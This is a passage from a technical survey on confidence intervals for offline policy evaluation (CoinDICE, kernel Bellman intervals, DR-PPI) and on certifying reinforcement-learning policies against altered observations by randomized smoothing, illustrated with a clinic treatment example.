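The Reacher test, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, is the most like the problems for which people want certificates, but it is weaker evidence. The log has 25 trajectories of 100 steps. Dai and colleagues check CoinDICE's intervals against the median estimate from a large ensemble of networks trained on offline data, rather than the policy's true value. For the baselines they use the median of many importance-weighted estimates. If all the networks shared a bias, an interval could therefore miss the true value and still be counted as covering it. Even by this lenient measure, CoinDICE's coverage falls short, which Dai and colleagues attribute to difficulty in solving the optimisation.

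### The guarantee for a finite log

The 3.84 is justified only in the limit of an infinitely long log. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample theorem for the chi-squared version. It widens the interval at both ends by

$$\kappa_n=\frac{11M\xi}{6n}+\frac{2C_\ell M}{n}\Big(1+2\sqrt{\frac{\xi}{9n}}\Big),$$

where $M$ bounds the size of $\ell$ and $C_\ell$ bounds how fast $\ell$ changes with $\tau$ and $\beta$. To get coverage of $1-\alpha$, the analyst must set

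$$\xi=18\Big[\ln\frac{12}{\alpha}+c_1+2(d_\tau+d_\beta-1)\ln n\Big].$$

Here $d_\tau$ and $d_\beta$ are the VC dimensions of the function classes for $\tau$ and $\beta$, which measure how flexible the classes are. The term $c_1$ is $2c+\ln d_\tau+\ln d_\beta+d_\tau+d_\beta-1$ for a constant $c$.

For very simple classes with dimensions 5 and 6, a log of 10,000 rows, $\alpha=0.05$, and $c=0$, $\xi$ is about 3,656 instead of 3.84, which makes the reweighted interval about 31 times as wide. The first term of $\kappa_n$ adds another $0.67M$ at each end. A neural network has a far larger dimension. Dai and colleagues call the bound conservative and use the asymptotic version in all their experiments, so no published test supports using the finite-sample interval in practice.

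The theorem's constants also need correcting before use. The formula for $\xi$ in the main text has its signs reversed and would give a negative number; the version above follows from the probability bound. One statement in the appendix sets $\xi$ to the chi-squared quantile, but with that value (3.84) the theorem's lower bound on coverage is negative. The appendix's final expression for $M$ also contains $1-\gamma$ where the line before it requires $1+\gamma$. With the clinic's figures (ratios up to 3.8, Q-values up to 9.1), the printed expression gives an $M$ of about 8 and the corrected one about 70. The lemmas behind the theorem concern a quantity between 0 and $M$, but $\ell$ can lie between $-M$ and $M$, a range twice as large.

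These slips do not affect the asymptotic result, but an analyst cannot get a valid finite-sample certificate by copying the formulas. Even with a million rows, the first correction term would be about $0.01M$, or 0.7 with the clinic's corrected $M$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Intervals from every plausible Q-function

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses a different method, based on kernels, to construct an interval with a finite-sample guarantee. The interval's endpoints are the lowest and highest policy values among all candidate $Q$ functions consistent with the logged data.

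To test a candidate, they look at its residual $\hat R_i=r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)$ on each row. Averaging the squared residuals would be a mistake, because even the true Q-function has nonzero residuals on single rows. In the clinic, a treated patient either recovers or doesn't, and neither result equals the average. The kernel Bellman loss multiplies residuals from pairs of rows instead:

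$$\hat L(Q)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\hat R_i\,K(x_i,x_j)\,\hat R_j.$$

The kernel $K$ is large when state-action pairs $x_i$ and $x_j$ are similar. Systematic errors in one region of the state space add up, while chance errors on different rows tend to cancel. With unlimited data that covers every state-action pair, the loss is zero only for the true Q-function.

The candidate set contains every $Q$, within a chosen function class, whose loss is at most

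$$\lambda=2\ell_{\max}\Big(\frac{n-1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac1n\Big),\qquad \ell_{\max}=\frac{4K_{\max}r_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The true Q-function meets the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proposition that uses this threshold is printed with "$\le1-\delta$", but its proof needs "$\ge$". With fixed features, finding the interval's limits is a convex problem that a standard solver can solve exactly, so the analyst need not worry about a badly trained network.

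These intervals can be very wide. With rewards and kernel values of at most 1, a discount of 0.9, 10,000 rows and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is about 15.4. Adding a constant $b$ to every Q-value shifts each residual by only $0.1b$, so a $b$ of 39 would still pass, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The width would then depend mostly on the restrictions on the function class and very little on the data. Feng and colleagues still got informative intervals in two small control tasks, Inverted-Pendulum and Puck-Mountain, using ten features and averaging over 50 trials. The intervals contained the true value and narrowed as the amount of logged data grew. Using fewer features also narrowed them, but Feng and colleagues warn that this makes the true Q-function more likely to lie outside the class.

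The 2021 paper keeps the kernel loss but uses a stronger inequality and computes the limits differently. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting limits as an order of magnitude tighter. The paper also relaxes the assumption about the data, so physicians may choose patients and treatments in any way that depends on the past, as long as each reward and next state follow the same probabilities given the current state and action. The data can therefore include five successive rows from one patient, but still not treatments based on private judgements missing from the recorded state.

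An assumption this weak does not guarantee a narrow interval, so the analyst learns the width only after computing the interval. For example, if the log consisted of one transition copied 10,000 times, the extra copies would not shrink the interval.

### Models and synthetic data

Bootstrapping with a model is easier to explain to a clinic. The analyst draws 200 whole patients from the log with replacement, which keeps each patient's rows together, then estimates the recovery probabilities from them and computes the target policy's value. After a few thousand repetitions, the 5th percentile of the results is a lower limit. Feng and colleagues note that bootstrap guarantees are usually asymptotic and that the method is slow, since every repetition reruns the whole evaluation. CoinDICE, by comparison, needs only two optimisations. A bootstrap also can't detect that the model has the wrong form,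 because every repetition contains the same mistake, and with a long log the interval narrows around a wrong value.

PERRY is a pair of methods by Mandyam and colleagues that use a model's synthetic trajectories without trusting them. For the average value over all starting states, DR-PPI splits the $m$ logged trajectories in half. It fits a generative model to one half, simulates $N$ trajectories under the target policy, and uses the other half, $D_2$, to correct the result:

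$$\hat V_1=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\tilde J_i+\frac2m\sum_{j\in D_2}\big(\omega_jJ_j-\bar J_j\big).$$

Here $\tilde J_i$ is a simulated total, $\omega_jJ_j$ is the importance-weighted total of a real patient, and $\bar J_j$ is the model's average total from that patient's starting state. If the simulated totals are too high on average, $\bar J_j$ is too high by the same amount on average, and the correction removes this error. The analyst then swaps the halves, averages the two estimates and forms a normal confidence interval.

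DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of runs, with 50 runs per task (25 for the HalfCheetah robot). On a sepsis simulator, simply pooling real and synthetic trajectories gave a far narrower interval, 0.008 wide, but it missed the true value.

The gain over ordinary importance weighting was modest. On the sepsis simulator, DR-PPI's interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for importance weighting with a bootstrap. On an inventory task, the widths were 1,918 and 1,982, for a policy worth −429. On HalfCheetah and on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, DR-PPI's interval was slightly wider than the bootstrap interval. The correction still contains $\omega_j$, so synthetic data do not remove the long-horizon problem. Mandyam and colleagues clip the largest weights to keep the intervals manageable, but their theory does not account for the resulting bias.

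DR-PPI also requires knowing the behaviour policy. On the inventory task, the true behaviour policy chose each of eleven actions with probability 1/11, about 0.09. When the analyst's probabilities for ten of them were off by 0.01, coverage fell to 90%, and at 0.02 it fell to 82%. Hospitals seldom know that precisely how likely their physicians are to choose each treatment.

The other method, CP-Gen, is for patients who start in one particular state. It uses conformal prediction, which estimates the likely size of the next error from past errors, to build an interval for the difference between real and simulated totals. It then adds this interval to the model's average. Measured coverage was 92% to 98%. However, the theorem guarantees coverage of the difference for an individual trajectory, on average over starting states, which isn't quite a guarantee for an expected value. For example, if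 a policy's total is 0 for 99 patients in 100 and −1,000 for the other one, the central 95% of totals is exactly 0, but the expected value is −10.

### Which interval to use

| Method | Needs the behaviour policy | Guarantee | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weights with Hoeffding's inequality | Yes | Any number of independent trajectories | Very few steps and many trajectories |
| CoinDICE | No | As the log grows, with independent rows and adequate features | Long horizons and a large log with good support |
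| Kernel interval | No | Any log size, if the function class contains the true Q-function | Long horizons where a finite-sample guarantee is essential |
| Bootstrap with a model | No | Usually only as the log grows | Small problems with a well-understood model, or a cross-check |
| DR-PPI | Yes | As the log and the simulations grow | Short, random tasks with a good simulator |

For a long-horizon problem, the practical choice is usually between CoinDICE and a kernel interval. It makes sense to compute the kernel interval first, because it carries the stronger guarantee. If its lower limit is high enough to approve the policy, the analyst can stop there. If the interval is too wide, CoinDICE may give a useful one, but anyone relying on it should know that its 95% confidence level is approximate and should ask for a coverage test on a simulator with a similar horizon and amount of data. An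 analyst who plans to try both methods also needs to divide the permitted error between them.

### How an interval goes wrong

**Thin data support.** Suppose the physicians had treated only five ill patients in the 1,000 rows, and all five had recovered. Reweighting cannot produce a failed treatment if the log contains none, so CoinDICE would compute its lower limit as if recovery were certain, giving about 0.81. But five recoveries out of five are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true recovery rate of 0.55, which would make the policy worth 0.72. The bootstrap has the same problem because it only resamples the log.

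The problem is visible in the correction ratios, where the ratio for treated ill patients would be about 35 instead of 3.8. The effective sample size, $(\sum\tau_i)^2/\sum\tau_i^2$, is a useful summary of these ratios, and it is 516 rows for the original log and about 136 for this one. When a few rows carry this much weight, the analyst should either bound their outcomes separately with an exact binomial limit or change the target policy to avoid the poorly recorded action. If the log has no treated ill patients, the exact linear programme has no finite solution, which makes the gap easy to notice, whereas a neural network extrapolates from other patients, which hides it.

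**Dependent rows.** Suppose patients differ in ways that the reading doesn't record, and the errors within one patient's rows have a correlation of 0.2. With five rows per patient, the estimate's variance is 1.8 times what it would be if the rows were independent, and a nominal 95% interval that ignores the correlation contains the true value only about 86% of the time. The analyst can check for this by bootstrapping individual rows, then whole patients, and comparing the widths of the two intervals. If the patient-level interval is clearly wider, the patient should be the unit of analysis, which gives the clinic 200 observations instead of 1,000.

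CoinDICE computes its lower limit by minimizing over $\beta$ and $w$, with a maximization over $\tau$ nested between the two minimizations. Stopping the search over $\tau$ early makes the reported limit too low, which is safe, but stopping the search over $\beta$ or $w$ early makes it too high. Either error can remain even after a training run has stopped changing.

Repeating such a run from different random starts often gives different limits. The constraints provide a more direct check, because under the final weights the average of $\Delta$ should be close to zero and the average of $\tau$ close to 1. The analyst can also hold $\tau$ and $w$ fixed and continue minimising over $\beta$ alone. If the limit keeps falling, the earlier figure was not a lower limit. When several runs pass these checks but still disagree, it is prudent to report the lowest result. Kernel intervals with fixed features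 avoid the problem because the solver can verify that it has reached the optimum.

### Choosing the policy on the same data

The coverage theorems apply to a single policy fixed before anyone looks at the log. Dai and colleagues also propose training a policy to maximise its own lower confidence limit. This is a sensible way to learn cautiously, but the maximised limit no longer has 95% coverage.

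Suppose a clinic compares twenty equally good policies, each with an independent one-sided 95% lower limit, and picks the one with the highest limit. Because the policies have the same true value, the highest limit is too high whenever any of the twenty is, which happens with probability $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$. Policies evaluated on the same log are usually correlated, so the probability is often lower, but picking the highest limit still favours policies whose values were overestimated by chance.

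One remedy is to split the log. The clinic trains and chooses policies with half the patients, then computes the limit for the chosen policy with the other half. Since the second half wasn't used to choose the policy, the ordinary guarantee applies. The clinic must split the log by patient, because having rows from the same patient in both halves would make the halves dependent. Halving the data widens the margin by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which lowers the clinic's limit only from about 0.790 to 0.782.

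The alternative is to keep all the data and divide the permitted error among the candidates. With twenty policies, each gets a one-sided lower limit with 0.25% error instead of 5%. The chance that any limit is too high is then at most 5%, however the limits are correlated, so the clinic can choose freely among the policies. The limit would be about 0.777 if all twenty were estimated as precisely as the original policy.

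Under the normal approximation, dividing a 5% error probability among five candidates gives each 1% and a margin of 2.33 standard errors, the same margin as evaluating one policy on half the data at 5%. Dividing the error gives a smaller margin than splitting the data when there are fewer than five candidates, and a larger one when there are more. It also requires a list of candidates fixed in advance. A learner that adjusts its policy continuously has no such list, so its policy needs fresh data. The two methods can also be combined. For example, a clinic could use half the data to choose three finalists, then use the other half to compute a limit for each with 1.67% error.

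The same rule applies to every choice that affects the reported limit, including the features, the network and the type of interval. Mandyam and colleagues recommend computing both DR-PPI and a bootstrapped importance-weighting interval and using the narrower one. That choice depends on the data meant to certify the policy, so each interval should get half the permitted error, or the analyst should choose between them on separate data. Similarly, if a clinic wants the option of testing a second candidate on the same held-out patients when the first fails, it has to set aside part of the 5% for that test before it sees the first result.

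## Bounding the reward lost to altered observations by adding noise to the policy

A confidence interval for policy value assumes that the deployed policy receives true sensor readings, which is false if an attacker alters them. In the clinic, it is easy to see how far a reading must move before the action changes, but nobody can tell this by inspecting a neural network with thousands of inputs. Adding random noise to the observation gives a limit on the lost reward that holds for any network.

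### Why averaging over noise limits change

Take any function $f$ of the observation with values between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy treats a patient. Its smoothed version averages $f$ over Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\Delta)],\qquad \Delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

If an attacker shifts the observation by $\delta$, the noisy observations follow the same bell curve with its centre moved by $\delta$. When $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two curves mostly overlap, so the policy receives nearly the same mix of noisy observations as before. The average of $f$ therefore cannot change much, even if $f$ itself jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere.

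Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the average is $p$ without an attack, then with a shift of length $\|\delta\|$ it is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big).$$

The clinic's policy reaches this limit. With $\sigma=1$, a reading of 6 is one standard deviation above the threshold of 5, so the policy treats with probability 0.84. A shift of 1.5 puts the reading half a standard deviation below the threshold and lowers the probability to 0.31, which is the largest drop this shift can cause in any function that starts at 0.84.

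The limit does not depend on the number of inputs, so it is the same for a single reading as for an image. Noise at right angles to the shift has the same distribution with or without the attack, so only the noise along the shift matters.

### Certifying a single action

Wu and colleagues apply this to a Q-network with a finite list of actions. They average each action's Q-value over the noise and choose the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible Q-values. A shift lowers $\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ by at most the same amount, so the action cannot change while the shift is shorter than

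$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big).$$

This is the certified radius. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6 it is $0.29\sigma$.

In practice the averages come from a finite number of noise samples. With 10,000 samples and 5% permitted error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2% of the Q-value range for each action, so the best action must lead by at least 2.4% of the range before the method certifies any radius. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from sampled trajectories and clip the network's outputs to it, so a poor estimate changes the policy slightly but does not invalidate the radius.

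Averaging Q-values can produce a different policy from adding noise once and then deciding. In the clinic example, treatment does no harm, so its average Q-value is higher at every reading. The averaged policy therefore treats everybody, and no shift in the reading can change that. Yet the formula certifies a radius of only 0.35 at a reading of 6, because it uses just the two averages and must hold even for the worst function that could have produced them.

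### From one decision to a whole episode

A policy can keep its reward even when some of its actions change. In the game Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius rises as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and stays low just after the ball starts moving towards the opponent, when the agent's actions hardly matter. A certificate that required every action to stay the same would be limited by those moments, even though they have little effect on the reward.

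To certify the reward directly, they treat the whole episode as one function. The policy adds a fresh noise sample to each observation and acts on the result. If each of the attacker's $H$ shifts to the observations has length at most $\varepsilon$, concatenating them gives one vector of length at most $\sqrt{H\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt H$. The concatenated noise samples form a Gaussian vector with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. An attack on the whole episode therefore moves the centre of the noise by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H/\sigma$ standard deviations.

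Wu and colleagues derive two bounds from this. The expectation bound uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can change per unit of shift. If returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the average return under attack is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[J]-(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}.$$

The percentile bound does not need the range. It says that the $p$-th percentile of returns under attack is at least the $p'$-th percentile without attack, where

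$$p'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon\sqrt H/\sigma\big).$$

The analyst knows the unattacked percentile only from $m$ sampled returns, so chance error enters here too. The $k$-th smallest return exceeds the true percentile only if fewer than $k$ of the samples fall at or below that percentile. The analyst therefore uses the largest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{m}{i}(p')^i(1-p')^{m-i}\le\alpha,$$

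where $\alpha$ is the permitted error.

### A worked case

Suppose an episode has 200 steps, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the attacker can shift each observation by 0.05. The total shift is $0.05\sqrt{200}=0.71$ standard deviations. Since $\Phi(-0.71)=0.24$, the median return under attack is at least the 24th percentile of returns without attack. From 1,000 sampled returns at 95% confidence, the certified figure is about the 218th smallest. (The 240th would be the natural estimate, and the other 22 places pay for sampling error.)

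The expectation bound does much worse. It subtracts $0.80\times0.71$, or 56% of the reward range, before accounting for sampling error. A policy that averages 80% of the range would get a bound of 24%.

Half of that loss is avoidable. The proof bounds the slope of the smoothed function by multiplying the noise by the full range of returns. Subtracting the midpoint of the range from every return leaves the slope unchanged, and the shifted returns are at most half the range in absolute value, so the true constant is half as large. This reduces the loss to 28% and raises the bound for the same policy to 52%. The normal-distribution formula used for single decisions gives a slightly higher bound, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.8)-0.71)=55\%$.

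If the attacker shifts each observation by 0.2, the total shift is 2.83, and the median return under attack is only guaranteed to be at or above the 0.23rd percentile of returns without attack. With 1,000 samples, there is a 10% chance that no return falls that low. Even the smallest return therefore fails the 5% test, so no order statistic can serve as a bound.

More sampling helps a little. The analyst can use the smallest return once they have about 1,280 samples, and the 16th smallest with 10,000. Wu and colleagues replace the binomial sum with a normal approximation, which is unreliable this far into the tail. Without a continuity correction, it would allow the smallest of 1,155 returns, where the real chance of error is 6.7%. The exact sum is easy to compute and avoids the approximation.

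Also, the policy value is an average, so a bound on the median does not bound it. If 60% of episodes earn 100 and the rest lose 1,000, the median is 100 and the average is −340.

### Attackers who react

The long-vector argument assumes that the attacker fixes all the shifts before the episode begins, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their episode-level bounds do not cover an attacker who adapts. The bounds therefore do not cover any attack that computes each shift from the current observation, including the one that Wu and colleagues use to test them, because that observation depends on earlier noise. For example, whether a clinic patient is ill in the third week depends on whether the policy treated them in the second, which depended on that week's noise. An attacker who lowers the reading only when the patient is ill is reacting to that earlier noise.

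*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a two-step episode to show where the plain argument fails. The agent's first action can reveal which way the noise pushed the first observation. The attacker can then shift the second observation one way if that noise was positive and the other way if it was negative. Over many episodes, the pair of noisy observations no longer follows a single bell curve with a shifted centre. The overlap calculation therefore no longer applies, because it compares two curves of identical shape.

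Their repair extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing. Among all events that have probability $p$ without an attack, the lemma identifies the one whose probability a given attack reduces most. This event consists of the outcomes whose likelihood under the attack is smallest relative to their likelihood without it. For a fixed shift of Gaussian noise, the event has a flat boundary, as in the clinic example. For an attacker who reacts, the event can have such a complicated shape that calculating its probability directly may be impractical.

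Kumar and colleagues avoid the calculation by simplifying the attacker. They first show that the attacker gains nothing by randomising, because some fixed rule for choosing shifts does at least as well. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. Once the history up to a given step is fixed, so is the attacker's shift at that step, and the noise is again an ordinary Gaussian around it. Because the noise has equal spread in all directions, only the length of the shift matters. In the worst case, the attacker therefore does just as well by moving any remaining budget one step earlier. Repeating this move puts the entire budget on the first observation, when the attacker has nothing yet to react to.

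What remains is a single shifted bell curve. If an outcome has probability at least $p$ without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),\qquad\text{for every attack with}\quad\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}\le B.$$

The theorem assumes the attacker has a total budget $B$ for the whole episode, measured in Euclidean length. The attacker may spread it evenly or use it all at once, and may decide as the episode unfolds. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game that attains the bound, which proves that nobody can improve it without assuming more about the environment or the policy.

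If an attacker can change each observation by at most $\varepsilon$, the changes over $H$ steps have a combined $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. Setting $B=\varepsilon\sqrt H$ gives the percentile formula of Wu and colleagues. Their percentile bound is therefore valid against attackers who react, although their proof does not show this. The 218th smallest return in the worked case remains a valid bound. The same certificate covers an attacker who applies the whole 0.71 to one observation.

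Many policies take several recent frames as input. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame only once, when it first arrives, and draw the noise for it once. The alteration and the noise stay with the frame as long as the policy uses it. Someone who redraws the noise for stored frames at every step is running a different policy and cannot simply reuse the certificate.

### From percentiles to averages and failure rates

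The theorem applies to any event, so an analyst can apply it to "the return is above $x$" for every threshold $x$. Adding up the resulting probabilities gives a lower bound on the average return. The estimates must hold at every threshold at once, so Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of returns. With 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, it gives every estimated probability a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points.

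For some tasks, an exact binomial interval gives better bounds. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a point for each step the pole stays up. Kumar and colleagues computed a separate exact interval for the chance that the pole is still up at each of the 200 steps, allotting each interval 1/200 of the 5% error. The final bounds were slightly higher than those from the general inequality.

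CORE-RL (October 2026) also uses exact binomial intervals, applying them to failure rates. If a policy completes 1,000 unattacked episodes without failure, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. A total shift of 0.71 standard deviations raises the certified limit to 2.1%. With 20 failures in 1,000 episodes, the same shift raises the limit from 2.9% to about 12%. The limits rise this much because even a modest shift greatly increases the probability in the tail of a distribution.

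The theorem constrains the lower part of the reward distribution as well as its centre, so it can also bound the average reward of, say, the worst tenth of episodes. Li and colleagues seek certified lower bounds for risk-sensitive objectives, which give bad outcomes extra weight.

### Searching the possible trajectories

Episode-level smoothing uses no information about how the environment works, so its bound must also hold for environments where one altered observation can ruin all later reward. Kumar and colleagues got useful bounds for a version of Pong that ends after one goal, but not for the full game, which ends when either player reaches 21. Play in the full game nearly starts over after each goal, so an attacker has to keep altering observations in every round, but the theorem cannot account for this.

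The certificate fails in the same way for the clinic. Under an attack of 1.5 every week, the smoothed policy's actual value is 0.75, because one missed treatment removes only part of a patient's future reward. But the total shift over 50 weeks is 10.6 standard deviations, so the certified value is zero to more than twenty decimal places. Bounding each week's reward separately gives a tighter bound, because only earlier readings can affect that reward, though the certified value is still only about 0.05.

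Wu and colleagues have another method that does use the environment. It starts from the averaged-Q policy and its certified radii. For each state, the method calculates a radius for the runner-up action, another for the third-best action, and so on. It uses these radii to list every action that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ could make the policy choose.

The search begins with no attack and follows the single resulting trajectory. It then raises $\varepsilon$ to the next value at which some action on that trajectory could change, adds a branch, follows the new trajectory to its end and records the lowest total reward found so far. No new action becomes possible between these critical values, so a finite list of them gives a bound for every $\varepsilon$ in the range searched. Because the search follows every action that an attack could cause, the bound also holds against attackers who react.

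The method requires a deterministic environment, which excludes the clinic, and a program that can return to earlier states. The bound applies to only one starting state. In the worst case, the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, so two possible actions at each of 200 steps would give $2^{200}$ trajectories. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its running total reaches the lowest total already found. Even so, runs took between a few hours and five days.

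Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error in each state, and give the overall confidence as $0.95^N$ when $N$ of the visited states are open to attack. They expect $N$ to be small in practice, but their threat model lets the attacker alter every observation, and the confidence falls below one half with only 14 such states. Dividing the 5% among the states would keep the overall confidence at 95% or more. This would only raise the sampling margin from 1.2% of the Q-value range to about 2% for 200 states, or about 3% for a million.

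### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on Pong, Cartpole, a highway-driving simulator and Freeway, a game in which the player crosses a busy road. The methods with the largest certified radii were SA-MDP, which penalises a network if a small shift changes its preferred action, and RadialRL, which trains against an estimate of the worst-case loss. On Freeway, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the radius reached 1.6 for RadialRL and more than 2 for SA-MDP. A shift of length 1.6 can change two pixels, but not three, from black to white, or it can change every pixel very slightly.

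The certified rewards were less impressive. On Freeway over 200 steps, the search certified 3 points for one version of SA-MDP at $\varepsilon=0.001$, and 2 points for RadialRL at $\varepsilon=1.2$ with $\sigma=0.75$. The percentile method could not have handled an attack of size 1.2, because even with 10,000 sampled returns its bound on the median is empty once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $0.24\sigma$, which is 0.18 here. On Pong, the search gave non-zero bounds only for very small attacks and little noise.

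To test how tight the bounds were, Wu and colleagues attacked the policies with a ten-step gradient method, which repeatedly moves the observation in the direction that does the most harm. No attacked reward fell below its certified bound. The bound from the search equalled the attacked reward over a wide range of attack sizes, so it was exact there for the starting states tested. The expectation bound was so loose that they call it impractical.

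Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate. On one-goal Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified average reward was higher than an ordinary agent's average reward under an actual attack. This is strong evidence for smoothing, because the certified reward accounts for the worst that any attacker could do, while the ordinary agent faced only one particular attack.

Under attack, the smoothed agents still earned rewards far above the certified lower bounds. The true worst-case reward lies somewhere between the two, but the experiment could not show whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak. The attack chooses how to alter an observation by averaging the network's output over 128 noise samples, whereas the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker cannot predict.

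### Training for a larger certificate

A policy trained without noise usually performs badly when noise is added to its observations, so Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may not give the best certificate, because training on noisy observations does not directly maximise the certified radius.

Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, adds a penalty whenever the Q-value of the best action exceeds the runner-up's by less than a chosen margin, because the radius formula allows a longer shift when this gap is wider. Adding the penalty directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values, so CAMP trains two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the usual way, while the network that will be deployed learns to imitate the reference network's action preferences and also receives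 the penalty. Imitation also discourages the deployed network from widening the gap by simply multiplying all its Q-values by ten, which would change no action and make nothing more robust.

Wang and colleagues report certified average returns up to twice those of earlier training methods, though a user should not expect a doubling on a new task. The certificate comes from applying the theorem of Kumar and colleagues to the trained policy, so an error in the reasoning behind the training penalty could lower the certified return but could not make the certificate false. CAMP is designed for Q-learning with a finite list of actions, so a policy that outputs a continuous dose or steering angle would need a different training method.

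### How much noise to add

Doubling $\sigma$ halves the attacker's shift in standard deviations, but it also gives the policy worse information. The clinic's equations give the exact values for its threshold policy when the attacker can shift every reading by 1.5:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Value without attack | Value under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
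| 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Very large | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With very large noise, the policy ignores the reading and treats half the time, at random. No attack on the reading can hurt it, and the certificate loses nothing, but the clinic no longer benefits from measuring. Treating at random does tolerably well here only because unnecessary treatment is harmless. In most problems, too much noise eventually lowers the values in both columns.

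The best amount of noise depends heavily on how the agent was trained. Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary Freeway agent did best with $\sigma$ around 0.1, while RadialRL and SA-MDP lost no unattacked performance even at $\sigma=4$. RadialRL's radius still peaked at $\sigma=1$, because more noise reduced the difference in value between its two best actions faster than it weakened the attack. On Pong, $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods.

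They advise computing the bound for several values of $\sigma$ and keeping the highest bound. This is another choice made using the data that certify the policy, so the permitted error has to cover all the candidates. Their experiments use twelve values. Dividing 5% among twelve would lower the certified return in the worked case from the 218th smallest to about the 204th, a small reduction in exchange for a valid bound.

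The deployed policy must keep the noise, and must use it in the way the chosen guarantee assumes. The percentile and expectation bounds apply to a policy that draws one noise sample per decision. The certified radius and the search apply to the averaged-Q policy. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues computed that average by evaluating the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each observation. This took between 2 and 9 seconds on their hardware, which is acceptable for a weekly clinic visit but too slow for driving.

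### The need to run the policy

These bounds start from the returns that the smoothed policy earns when nobody attacks it, which the researchers measure by running the policy. Wu and colleagues run 10,000 noisy episodes for each percentile bound, and their search takes actions in the environment to observe the next state and reward. Kumar and colleagues also run 10,000 episodes per certificate, which takes up to about 1.3 hours for one-goal Pong and up to 13 hours for the full game. Wang and colleagues run the trained agent repeatedly and record its returns.

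This takes only computing time in a game simulator, but in the clinic, 10,000 episodes would mean treating 10,000 patients with an unapproved policy. For an offline certificate, the same returns therefore have to be estimated from logged data.

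## Certifying an attacked policy from logged data alone

Yao and Du propose estimating these returns from the log. CoinDICE estimates the smoothed policy's return without an attack, and the smoothing guarantee then limits how much an attacker can lower it. The idea is good, but the paper doesn't fully develop it. Yao and Du posted the preprint on 28 September 2023, and Du withdrew it on 3 October with the comment that the theory and experiments were "only partial and incomplete". Its record lists no later version or journal publication. Results from other papers can fill most of the gaps.

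### The attacked return and the two algorithms

The quantity at stake is the attacked return,

$$J_\varepsilon(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,r\big(s_t,\pi(s_t+\delta_t)\big),\qquad \|\delta_t\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

and the aim is a lower limit on its expected value for the smoothed policy $\pi'(s_t)=\pi(s_t+\Delta_t)$, where $\Delta_t$ is Gaussian noise.

CoinDICE suits a smoothed policy well because it uses the target policy only to sample actions. For each logged row, it needs one action for a starting state and one for the row's next state. The analyst can sample each action without running the policy in the environment, by adding noise to the recorded observation and passing the result to the network.

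Yao and Du's Algorithm 2 draws a series of noise vectors, fixes the policy that this series produces, and runs the whole CoinDICE optimisation for it. It does this $m$ times and averages the results. If run $i$ gives an interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$, with the finite-sample correction $\kappa_i$ at each end, the claimed bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi')]\ \ge\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(l_i-\kappa_i)\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m(u_i-l_i+2\kappa_i)^2}.$$

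The last term is a Hoeffding margin with error probability $\eta$, meant to cover the use of only $m$ noise draws.

Algorithm 2 takes $m$ times as long as ordinary CoinDICE. Algorithm 3 avoids this by averaging the $m$ policies into one "mean" policy and running CoinDICE once. Yao and Du intend Algorithm 3 for linear function approximation, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action.

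Both algorithms are copied from a listing captioned as computing the upper confidence limit. Computing a lower limit requires the reweighting to favour rows with small contributions instead of large ones.

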